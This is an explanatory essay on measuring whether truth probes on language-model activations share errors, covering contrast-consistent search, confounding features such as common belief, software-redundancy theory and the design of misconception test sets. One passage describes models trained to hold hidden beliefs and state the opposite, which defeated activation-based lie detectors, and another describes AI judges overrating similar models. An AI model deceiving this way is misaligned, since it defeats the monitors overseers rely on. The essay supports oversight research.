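# Measuring whether truth probes make the same errors

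## What truth probes are and what their agreement can show

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text) to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's output doesn't always reflect the information inside it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. A model that learns by imitating human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. If the activations still separate true statements from false ones, a probe might recover the right answer when the output is wrong.

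Several probes tend to fit the available labels about equally well, and nobody can check them on the statements where they would be most useful. If the probes make different mistakes, their agreement is a reasonable basis for trusting an answer. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) presents an estimation method based partly on the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. Agreement adds little when classifiers make the same mistakes, and their individual accuracies don't show whether they do.

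### Activations, directions and scores

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and produces vectors of 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues take the vector at the last token of each statement. Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole statement.

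A linear probe multiplies each number in this vector h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The weight vector w is the probe's direction. The score measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and the constant b shifts the zero point. A threshold turns the score into "true" or "false". When the threshold is zero, the activations that score zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this boundary the truthfulness hyperplane in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

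Whether a probe is right about a particular statement depends on the threshold as well as the score. Many papers report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so two probes can rank every statement identically and still disagree about whether some are true, because their thresholds differ. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that no single threshold is comparable across fitting methods, or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

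### Fitting a probe with labels and without them

The usual supervised method is logistic regression. It converts each score s into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the weights that give high probabilities to the statements labelled true and low probabilities to those labelled false. A simpler alternative is the difference of means: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and take the vector from the false average to the true one,

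w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

These methods can give different directions on identical data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case where the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means stays along the truth direction as long as the feature varies independently of truth in the data. Marks and Tegmark also proved that if true and false statements have the same covariance and data are unlimited, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of that covariance gives the logistic regression direction.

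Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, needs no truth labels. It starts from a yes-no question and writes out both answers, producing a contrast pair in which one member must be true and the other false. The members also differ in a trivial way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS reduces this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" members and the average "No" activation from all the "No" members. It then looks for a direction that gives the members probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a small value of

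[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Alone it would permit a useless solution in which every probability is 0.5, and the right-hand term rules this out by pushing one member of each pair towards zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ with 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5.

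This objective does not determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so their reported results relied on a little outside information even though the method is unsupervised. They also ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. CCS was less accurate than logistic regression with labels, averaging 71.2% against 83.7% over ten datasets and five models. CCS is still attractive to pair with a supervised probe because it is trained without human labels, but this does not establish that the two make different errors.

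### Why several candidates survive

Part of the explanation is that the probe has more weights than training statements. In the simplest task in Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the probe has 4,096 weights and is trained on 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Adding to w any vector at right angles to all 1,116 training activations leaves every training score unchanged, and such vectors form a space of at least 2,980 dimensions. The resulting probes can still score a new statement differently if its activation has a component in that space.

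A fitting method picks one of these probes by a convention, such as a penalty on large weights, that has no special connection with truth. Without a penalty, the result can be worse than an arbitrary choice. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a linear predictor, pulls a probe's weight into directions where the activations barely vary and which contain mostly noise. This does not show that a penalty would lead to the directions the network uses. A probe's direction can also change with the random seed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies puzzle-solving networks rather than language models, reports this instability in several maze probes with accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9%.

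More labels rule out some of the directions that could separate true from false, but may still leave several. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of true and false material at once, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this to get a series of directions at right angles to one another. The first reached accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on transcripts about insider trading, and the next four also did well across the domains. So some of the redundancy is in the model itself and would remain even with plentiful labels.

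The probe builder's choices add more candidates, and the choice of training data has a large effect. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from sentences of the form "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a recheck of their transfer results, reports that a probe trained on "larger" sentences and tested on "smaller" ones had an accuracy of 0.07 in that model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The accuracy of 0.07 shows that a narrow training set can easily produce a direction for something other than truth. Probes trained on both kinds of sentence reached 0.97 on Spanish-English translations in both models, while a classifier that sees only the wording gets 0.49. This is good evidence that the activations hold something beyond surface form.

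A probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues' probes for city sentences were nearly perfect on those sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked true negations below false ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. Testing only on affirmative sentences would therefore give no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 6. The prompt also affects the result. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple factual tasks became almost orthogonal to those found without the question.

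Marks and Tegmark compared directions from different fitting methods by adding them to the activations of false translations and measuring how far the 13-billion-parameter model moved towards treating the translations as true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch, the logistic regression direction from city sentences scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. Both probes classified the translations with very similar accuracy, so two methods can evidently be about equally accurate without having found the same thing.

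Small differences in test accuracy also don't show which candidate to keep. Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes for deception, a property related to truth but distinct from it. On data like the training data, a logistic regression probe that averages over tokens had an AUROC of 1.000, and one that reads only the last token had 0.996. On two unfamiliar datasets pooled together, they fell to 0.722 and 0.571. The probe that scored lowest on the familiar data (0.948) came second on the unfamiliar data (0.696). Liu and colleagues saw a similar fall for truthfulness. Their logistic regression probe for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, was 82% accurate on held-out questions from that set but averaged 54% on eight other sets, where guessing gives 50%.

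Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers a geometric version of this explanation, in which the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. Ying and colleagues object that a probe may fail to transfer only because its training set was too narrow to lead to the general direction, since probes trained on all domains together worked on all of them. Their objection seems right, but it does not help much with choosing a probe, because on their account general and specific directions coexist and a probe may capture a mixture of them.

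Marks and Tegmark restricted their data to simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that such data cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". A probe for truth and a probe for popular opinion would both classify "The city of Paris is in France" as true, so more labels of this kind would not help tell them apart. The probes would differ on misconceptions, meaning false statements that many people believe or true ones that many deny, but trusted labels for those are scarcer.

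### What agreement is worth

An error is a statement that a truth probe classifies wrongly, and a joint error is one that two probes both classify wrongly. A disagreement is a statement that they classify differently. Each probe can only answer true or false, so exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree. When both are wrong, they must give the same answer, so every joint error looks like confirmation. If there were five possible answers, two mistaken probes might choose different ones, which would reveal that at least one was wrong.

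It follows that agreement combines two cases, both right and both wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper with the same title as the one from 2017, write the agreement rate of two classifiers in terms of their error rates e₁ and e₂ and their joint error rate e₁₂:

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Under error independence, where one probe's being wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong, the joint error rate is the product e₁e₂. To allow for dependence, record each probe's result on a statement as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation, phi, is the Pearson correlation between these two records. If both probes have the error rate p, the covariance of the records is the joint error rate minus p², and each record has variance p(1 − p). Phi is the covariance divided by the variance, which rearranges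 to

joint error rate = p² + phi · p(1 − p)

Both probes are right on a share 1 − 2p + e₁₂ of the statements. Dividing this by the agreement rate gives the quantity of interest, the chance that an answer is right given that the probes agree on it:

reliability of agreement = (1 − 2p + e₁₂) / (1 − 2p + 2e₁₂)

The following table works this out for two probes that are each wrong 10% of the time. The figures are made up for illustration.

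| Error correlation (phi) | Both wrong | Both right | Probes agree | Answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |

If the probes' errors are independent, agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. At a phi of 0.5 the chance is about 6%, and the probes share more than half of their errors. At a phi of 1 they are wrong on exactly the same statements, so agreement leaves the chance of error at 10%. As phi rises from 0 to 1, the agreement rate rises from 82% to 100%. For fixed accuracies, then, a higher agreement rate is a bad sign, because it means the probes make more of their errors together.

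The calculation also assumes that each probe is right more often than not on the statements in question. If both probes were wrong 60% of the time (again an invented figure) and their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right only about 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a single probe's answer. The probes could be this unreliable on some statements and still have a low average error rate, if most of the statements tested were easy.

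Without labels, agreement rates can't determine how often probes err together unless one makes an assumption about how their errors depend on each other. For three or more classifiers with independent errors and better-than-chance accuracy, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell show that the pairwise agreement rates determine every error rate exactly. If the errors may be dependent, the equations have infinitely many solutions, and their method selects the one with the least dependence. That is a sensible default for many applications but unsafe here, because the question is whether the errors are dependent. In the illustrative table, two probes with 10% error rates and a phi of 0.5 agree 91% of the time. Two probes with independent errors and error rates of about 4.7% would also agree 91% of the time, and their agreed answers would be right 99.8% of the time.

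Accurate probes can give strongly correlated answers even when their errors are independent, because both track the truth. On an evenly balanced set of true and false statements, two probes with unrelated answers would agree half of the time, whereas the two probes with 10% error and independent mistakes agree on 82%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, makes the same point with observers who are each 95% accurate. They would agree 90.5% of the time even with independent errors, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

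*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with image classifiers, therefore subtracts the overlap that accuracy alone would produce before treating any remainder as a sign of shared errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this corrected measure is undefined for two perfectly accurate classifiers, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The same problem arises when two truth probes classify every statement in an easy set correctly. Their complete agreement on that set doesn't show whether they would fail together on harder statements.

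## Why separately built probes can fail on the same statements

Two probes built with different training data, fitting methods and random seeds can still make many of the same mistakes. They may have learned the same confounding feature, a property that coincides with truth in the training data but not everywhere. Or some statements may be harder than others for any probe, which is enough to correlate errors even if the probes share no misleading feature.

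### A shared confounding feature

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use an example from image classification to explain the problem. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand, a classifier can label every photograph correctly by detecting grass or sand. It may classify a cow on sand as a camel, and so may any other classifier trained on the same photographs.

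Levinstein and Herrmann argue that truth probes are especially vulnerable to this because researchers can only train and test them on statements that people can label with confidence. A true statement of this kind is usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online, present in textbooks and socially acceptable to assert, so a probe for any of these properties would do well on the available data. Researchers can remove some of the overlaps by choosing statements more carefully, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can remove all of them and still label every statement correctly.

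Mistaken labels make shared errors more likely, because a supervised probe learns to predict the label rather than the truth. One dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly true. If sentences like this are labeled "true", a probe for common belief fits the labels better than a probe for truth does.

Levinstein and Herrmann also found signs that real probes learn something other than truth. They trained small neural-network probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about several topics. On scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated scientific facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), they were only 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised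 accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. Later work improved on these results. *Truth is Universal*, which starts from this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

Negation can expose some confounding features because it reverses their relationship with truth. Marks and Tegmark measured this for likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to a text. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the log probability of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" correlated with their truth at 0.85. For the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked only likelihood would do well on the affirmative sentences and badly on the negated ones.

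Negating a simple fact doesn't separate common belief from truth. Hardly anyone believes that Paris is not in France, so negating "Paris is in France" makes it both false and rarely believed. Marks and Tegmark's simple facts can therefore separate truth from likely text but not from common belief. Two probes trained on such facts might both have learned common belief, and neither their accuracy nor their agreement on more facts of the same kind would reveal it.

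Probes that track different confounding features can also share some errors but not others. Two of the candidate features that Levinstein and Herrmann list are "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people". A probe for "true and commonly believed" would correctly reject a popular falsehood, while a probe for "believed by most people" would accept it. Both would wrongly reject a truth that most people deny. A test that used only popular falsehoods would therefore miss the dependence between the two probes' errors.

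#### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no truth labels, so it might seem to avoid the problem. But it only requires that a statement and its negation get opposite answers, and many properties other than truth satisfy this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question does. Let h be such a feature, with the value 1 or 0 for each question. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" member of each contrast pair the probability h and the "No" member the probability 1 − h. Its CCS loss is

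[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The left-hand term is zero because h cancels, and the right-hand term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. A probe for popular opinion, or for whether the question has an even number of letters, can therefore reach the lowest possible loss. The proof shows that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth, but it does not show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it.

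In practice, the feature CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews, where the correct answer was whether the review was positive or negative. They compared CCS with two other methods that use no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

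In one experiment, each prompt ended with a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". CCS, PCA and k-means had all predicted sentiment well without this word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. PCA and k-means instead predicted which word was at the end of the prompt. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes also predicted the word, with 100% accuracy, although these probes differed only in their random starting weights.

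A more realistic version replaced the random word with the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. Her opinion of each review was random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The methods work in quite different ways, so a researcher who used one to check another would have been reassured by their agreement, even on reviews that both got wrong.

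A subtler experiment conveyed Alice's opinion through worked examples in the prompt instead of stating it in the final question. The task was to identify a text's topic, and in the examples Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but performed well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company texts, so comparing CCS with either method would have exposed the problem, whereas comparing two CCS probes might not have.

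Training with labels avoided the problem in these experiments. Logistic regression did well in all of them, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy only on its training data. In the "Banana" and stated-opinion experiments, the distracting feature was random, so it could not predict the labels. But common belief does predict the labels on simple facts, so a supervised probe could learn it because it fits the labels, and a CCS probe could learn it because it is consistent under negation.

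Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA directly. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For true-or-false answers, this extra agreement measures how dependent their errors are, because two methods with fixed accuracies can agree more often only if they are wrong together more often.

These experiments used three models, all now old, and the effect varied between them. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

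Still, the problem will probably persist, because a model that predicts human text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and individuals believe. Such beliefs, including what most people believe, are roughly consistent under negation, so further consistency requirements would not necessarily exclude them.

### Uneven difficulty

Errors can be dependent even when no confounding feature is involved. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a study of N-version programming. Programmers working separately write several programs to the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers and define the difficulty function θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would give a wrong output for input x.

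For truth probes, x is a statement, and the population is all the probes that a procedure could have produced with different random seeds and samples of training data. The difficulty θ(x) is the share of those probes that misclassify x. A researcher could estimate it by refitting the probe many times.

Suppose that procedures A and B have the difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, and draw one probe from each, independently. The chance that both misclassify a particular statement x is θ_A(x) · θ_B(x). For a randomly chosen statement, the chance is the average of this product, E[θ_A θ_B]. Covariance is by definition the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and the average of each difficulty function is simply the procedure's error rate, e_A or e_B. It follows that

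P(both wrong) = e_A · e_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Eckhardt and Lee's own result covers the case where both versions come from one population. The two difficulty functions are then the same, and the covariance becomes a variance:

P(both wrong) = e² + Var(θ)

Unless all statements are equally difficult, the variance in difficulty is positive, and separately built probes of the same type will on average make more joint errors than error independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee considered uniform difficulty unlikely in most applications.

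They illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins don't influence each other, and are dependent only because the same condition applies to both.

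The effect can be much larger when a small group of statements is very hard. As a made-up example, suppose that each of two probes errs on 2% of the statements in an easy group, which makes up 90% of the total, and on 60% of those in a hard group, which makes up the other 10%. Within each group their errors are independent. Each probe's overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.8%

and the joint error rate is

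0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.6%

If errors were independent overall, the joint error rate would be 0.078², or 0.6%. The actual rate is 3.64%, about six times as high, and 99% of the joint errors are in the hard group. The error correlation (phi) is (0.0364 − 0.0061) / (0.078 × 0.922), or about 0.42.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from different populations, such as teams required to use different methods. This gives the formula with two difficulty functions. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, versions can have fewer joint errors than independence predicts. The table adds such a case to the example, also made up for illustration, by giving each probe a different hard group.

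| Which statements are hard | Each probe's error rate | Both wrong | Phi | Agreed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10% for both probes | 7.8% | 3.6% | 0.42 | 4.0% |
| None (difficulty is uniform) | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| A different 10% for each probe | 7.8% | 0.3% | −0.05 | 0.3% |

Accuracy is identical in all three rows, but when the probes agree, their answer is more than ten times as likely to be wrong in the top row as in the bottom row. This is a reason to pair probes built by substantially different procedures. However, a difference in method does not guarantee different errors. Logistic regression and CCS, for instance, may still misclassify the same statements.

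Adding more probes of the same kind doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. In the example with a shared hard group, a single probe is wrong on 7.8% of statements, a majority vote of three probes on 6.6%, and a vote of five on 6.8%. As the number of probes grows, the vote becomes almost always right on the easy group and almost always wrong on the hard group, where most probes err, so its error rate approaches 10%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs. When more than half of the population of programs fails on some inputs, a vote among a few programs may be more accurate than a vote among many.

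Difficulty can matter even when it is much lower than this. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have had a failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate would have taken seventeen programs.

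Some of this unevenness may arise because the model has no information about some obscure statements, so a probe will be wrong on about half of them. Changing the error rate in the hard group from 60% to 50% still gives a phi of 0.33 in the example, so probes can have strongly correlated errors even when nothing biases them towards the wrong answer. Error rates well above 50% are harder to explain by missing information and suggest that there is such a bias, which a shared confounding feature would produce. For example, two probes that track common belief instead of truth would have a difficulty close to 1 on misconceptions and close to 0 on ordinary facts.

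The formula gives an average over all the pairs of probes that the procedures might have produced, and a particular pair can differ from that average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs might never fail on the same input even if they come from a population in which failures are independent on average. The formula also assumes that the probes are drawn independently, which is not true of probes trained on the same statements. An unrepresentative sample or a wrong label affects both probes and can add joint errors that the difficulty functions do not account for.

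### Evidence from programs and whole models

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how uneven difficulty is in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

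Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

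About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. In one case, more than one programmer had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared background is not an obvious explanation. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

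Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be inherently harder, and that testing may remove unusual faults while leaving the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen to truth probes if researchers discard every candidate that does badly on the same set of easy facts. The surviving probes would be more accurate, but their remaining errors might overlap more.

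Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned that the result applied to one application and might not extend to others. They concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

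*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give rates of 12.7% and 33.3%. Pairs from the same company had higher rates. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they had the data, for architecture and size.

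This is evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but it can't be converted into an error correlation for truth probes. Kim and colleagues measure agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so their result doesn't show how often both are wrong. With only two possible answers, agreement on those questions would always be 100%. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

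In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure better suited to comparing probes. It subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone, and for plain true-or-false answers it reduces to error consistency (kappa). They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, using only models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so Goel and colleagues do not think that question difficulty explains this trend. Difficulty could still contribute to the similarity found at every level of capability.

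Both groups also studied using a model to judge another model's answers, in place of a human who has the correct ones. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Treating two probes' agreement as confirmation carries the same risk, because both may be making the same error.

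All of these studies compare whole programs or whole models. Two probes on one language model have much more in common, because they read activations that come from the same training data and the same weights. If the model never learned a fact, or learned a popular falsehood in its place, no fitting method can supply the missing information. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the errors of two such probes are positively correlated until a measurement shows otherwise. But the studies don't measure how strong that correlation is, and it could still be low for two probes that read different information from the activations.

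*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on the same models: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When a prompt induced the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Both probes and the output-probability classifier became much less accurate. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning. The results show that different-looking methods can all work in one setting and become unreliable together in another. They don't prove that the detectors failed on the same items, and detecting lies is a different task from classifying statements as true.

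*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) also provides evidence that methods applied to the same model can make different errors. It compared probes with direct questions, where the answer comes from the model's own output probabilities, using three sets of questions and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The two methods sometimes succeeded on different inputs, and combining them improved accuracy in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

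If the two methods had always been wrong on the same inputs, combining them could not have helped. But combining them removes only about a sixth of the errors, which is compatible with a substantial error correlation. In the made-up example with a shared hard group, a vote of three probes removes a similar share, lowering the error rate from 7.8% to 6.6%, even though phi is 0.42 for every pair. A direct question is also probably a more independent check than a second probe, because its answer depends on the layers between the probe and the output as well.

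## Assembling held-out labelled misconceptions

Measuring how often two truth probes are wrong together requires labelled statements that the probes get wrong. Probes make few errors on ordinary facts, and those few can give a misleading picture of how often errors are shared. Suppose two probes have both learned to track common belief, and a researcher tests them on 1,000 statements, 10 of which are misconceptions. Both probes are wrong on those 10, and each is also wrong on 20 ordinary facts that the other gets right. Each probe is then 97% accurate, and a third of its errors are shared. Without the misconceptions, the probes would each be about 98% accurate and share no errors.

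A test on the 10 misconceptions alone would give the opposite impression, because both probes would be wrong every time. The rate of joint errors depends heavily on which statements the test contains. A useful test set therefore separates ordinary facts from misconceptions and records which confounding feature each misconception is meant to test.

### Writing the statements

The first step is to list the confounding features that the probes might have learned. Any property that differs between the true and false statements in the probes' training data is a candidate. Common belief and likelihood belong on almost every list. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also mentions the opinions of a person who appears in the text, and cites earlier truth probes whose outputs correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

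For each feature, the researcher then writes statements where that feature conflicts with truth. The table gives illustrative examples for common belief.

| | Widely believed | Widely doubted |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. Paris is not in Japan. | Lightning can strike the same place twice. Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis. |
| False | Lightning never strikes the same place twice. Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. | Paris is in Japan. Paris is not in France. |

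A truth probe separates the rows of this table, while a common-belief probe separates the columns. The common-belief probe would be right about Paris and wrong about lightning and knuckles. Each cell has one statement with a negative word and one without, so a probe that only detects negation gets half of every cell right. This balance takes some effort because the natural way to correct a misconception is to negate it.

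The set needs true statements that few people believe as well as common misconceptions. If it contained only misconceptions, a probe that classified every statement as false would get a perfect score.

Negations should vary in form too. Ying and colleagues produced false versions of true claims by adding "not", changing a number ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes") or substituting a wrong name ("Berlin is the capital of France"). With this variety, a probe cannot do well just by responding to the word "not".

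Measuring a confounding feature is better than guessing it. Likelihood is easy to measure because the language model assigns a probability to any text, but popularity requires a survey. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) lists psychology misconceptions with average belief scores out of 100, including the claims that people learn best in their preferred learning style (85), that subliminal advertising can influence purchases (71), and that body language easily gives liars away (63). A researcher who judged popularity from memory might include famous myths that hardly anyone still believes, and these would not separate truth from popularity.

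A popular falsehood is often likely text as well, so a joint error on it doesn't show whether popularity or likelihood misled the probes. Statements that are likely but unpopular, or popular but unlikely, help to separate the two. Claims that people believed in an earlier era are also useful, because they can sound plausible without being popular today. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested truth probes on such claims in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, though they acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

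### Labels, families and what to hold out

Labels need checking against reliable sources, because wrong labels can make good probes appear to make the same errors. Suppose that two probes are each wrong about 20% of statements, that their errors are independent, and that 6% of the labels are wrong at random (all invented figures). When both probes are right about a mislabelled statement, both are marked wrong, which counts as a joint error. The measured error correlation (phi) is then 0.11, although the true value is 0. If both probes were perfect, phi would be 1, because both would be marked wrong on every mislabelled statement and no others.

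Statements about the same misconception form a family, which includes the false claim, its correction and any paraphrases. A probe that is wrong about one member will often be wrong about the others. Five versions of the knuckle myth therefore provide much less evidence than five separate myths, and sample size calculations have to allow for this. Each family should stay on one side of any data split.

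The researcher must also not use the misconceptions for any decision about the probes, including training and the choice of layer, threshold and sign. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for instance, doesn't determine which side of its boundary means "true". If a CCS probe is 10% accurate on the misconceptions and the researcher reverses its sign to suit them, its accuracy becomes 90% and the results no longer show the shared failure. The researcher should make all of these choices on separate data and then keep them fixed.

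Two probes that are both inaccurate on chat text can appear to share a misconception when the format is causing their errors. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and applied them to chat conversations, so they first tested the probes on ordinary facts in the chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, close to the AUROC of about 0.98 for probes trained in that format.

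For the same reason, every statement in the set should have the same surrounding text, unless context is the feature under test. Schouten and colleagues found that putting an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters before a statement often changed the probes' outputs, even though the added text had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

### What TruthfulQA can contribute

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known collection of labelled misconceptions. It contains 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. Each question has true and false reference answers and a supporting source. Lin and colleagues apply a strict standard of truth, so a claim that holds only within a tradition, such as astrology, counts as false.

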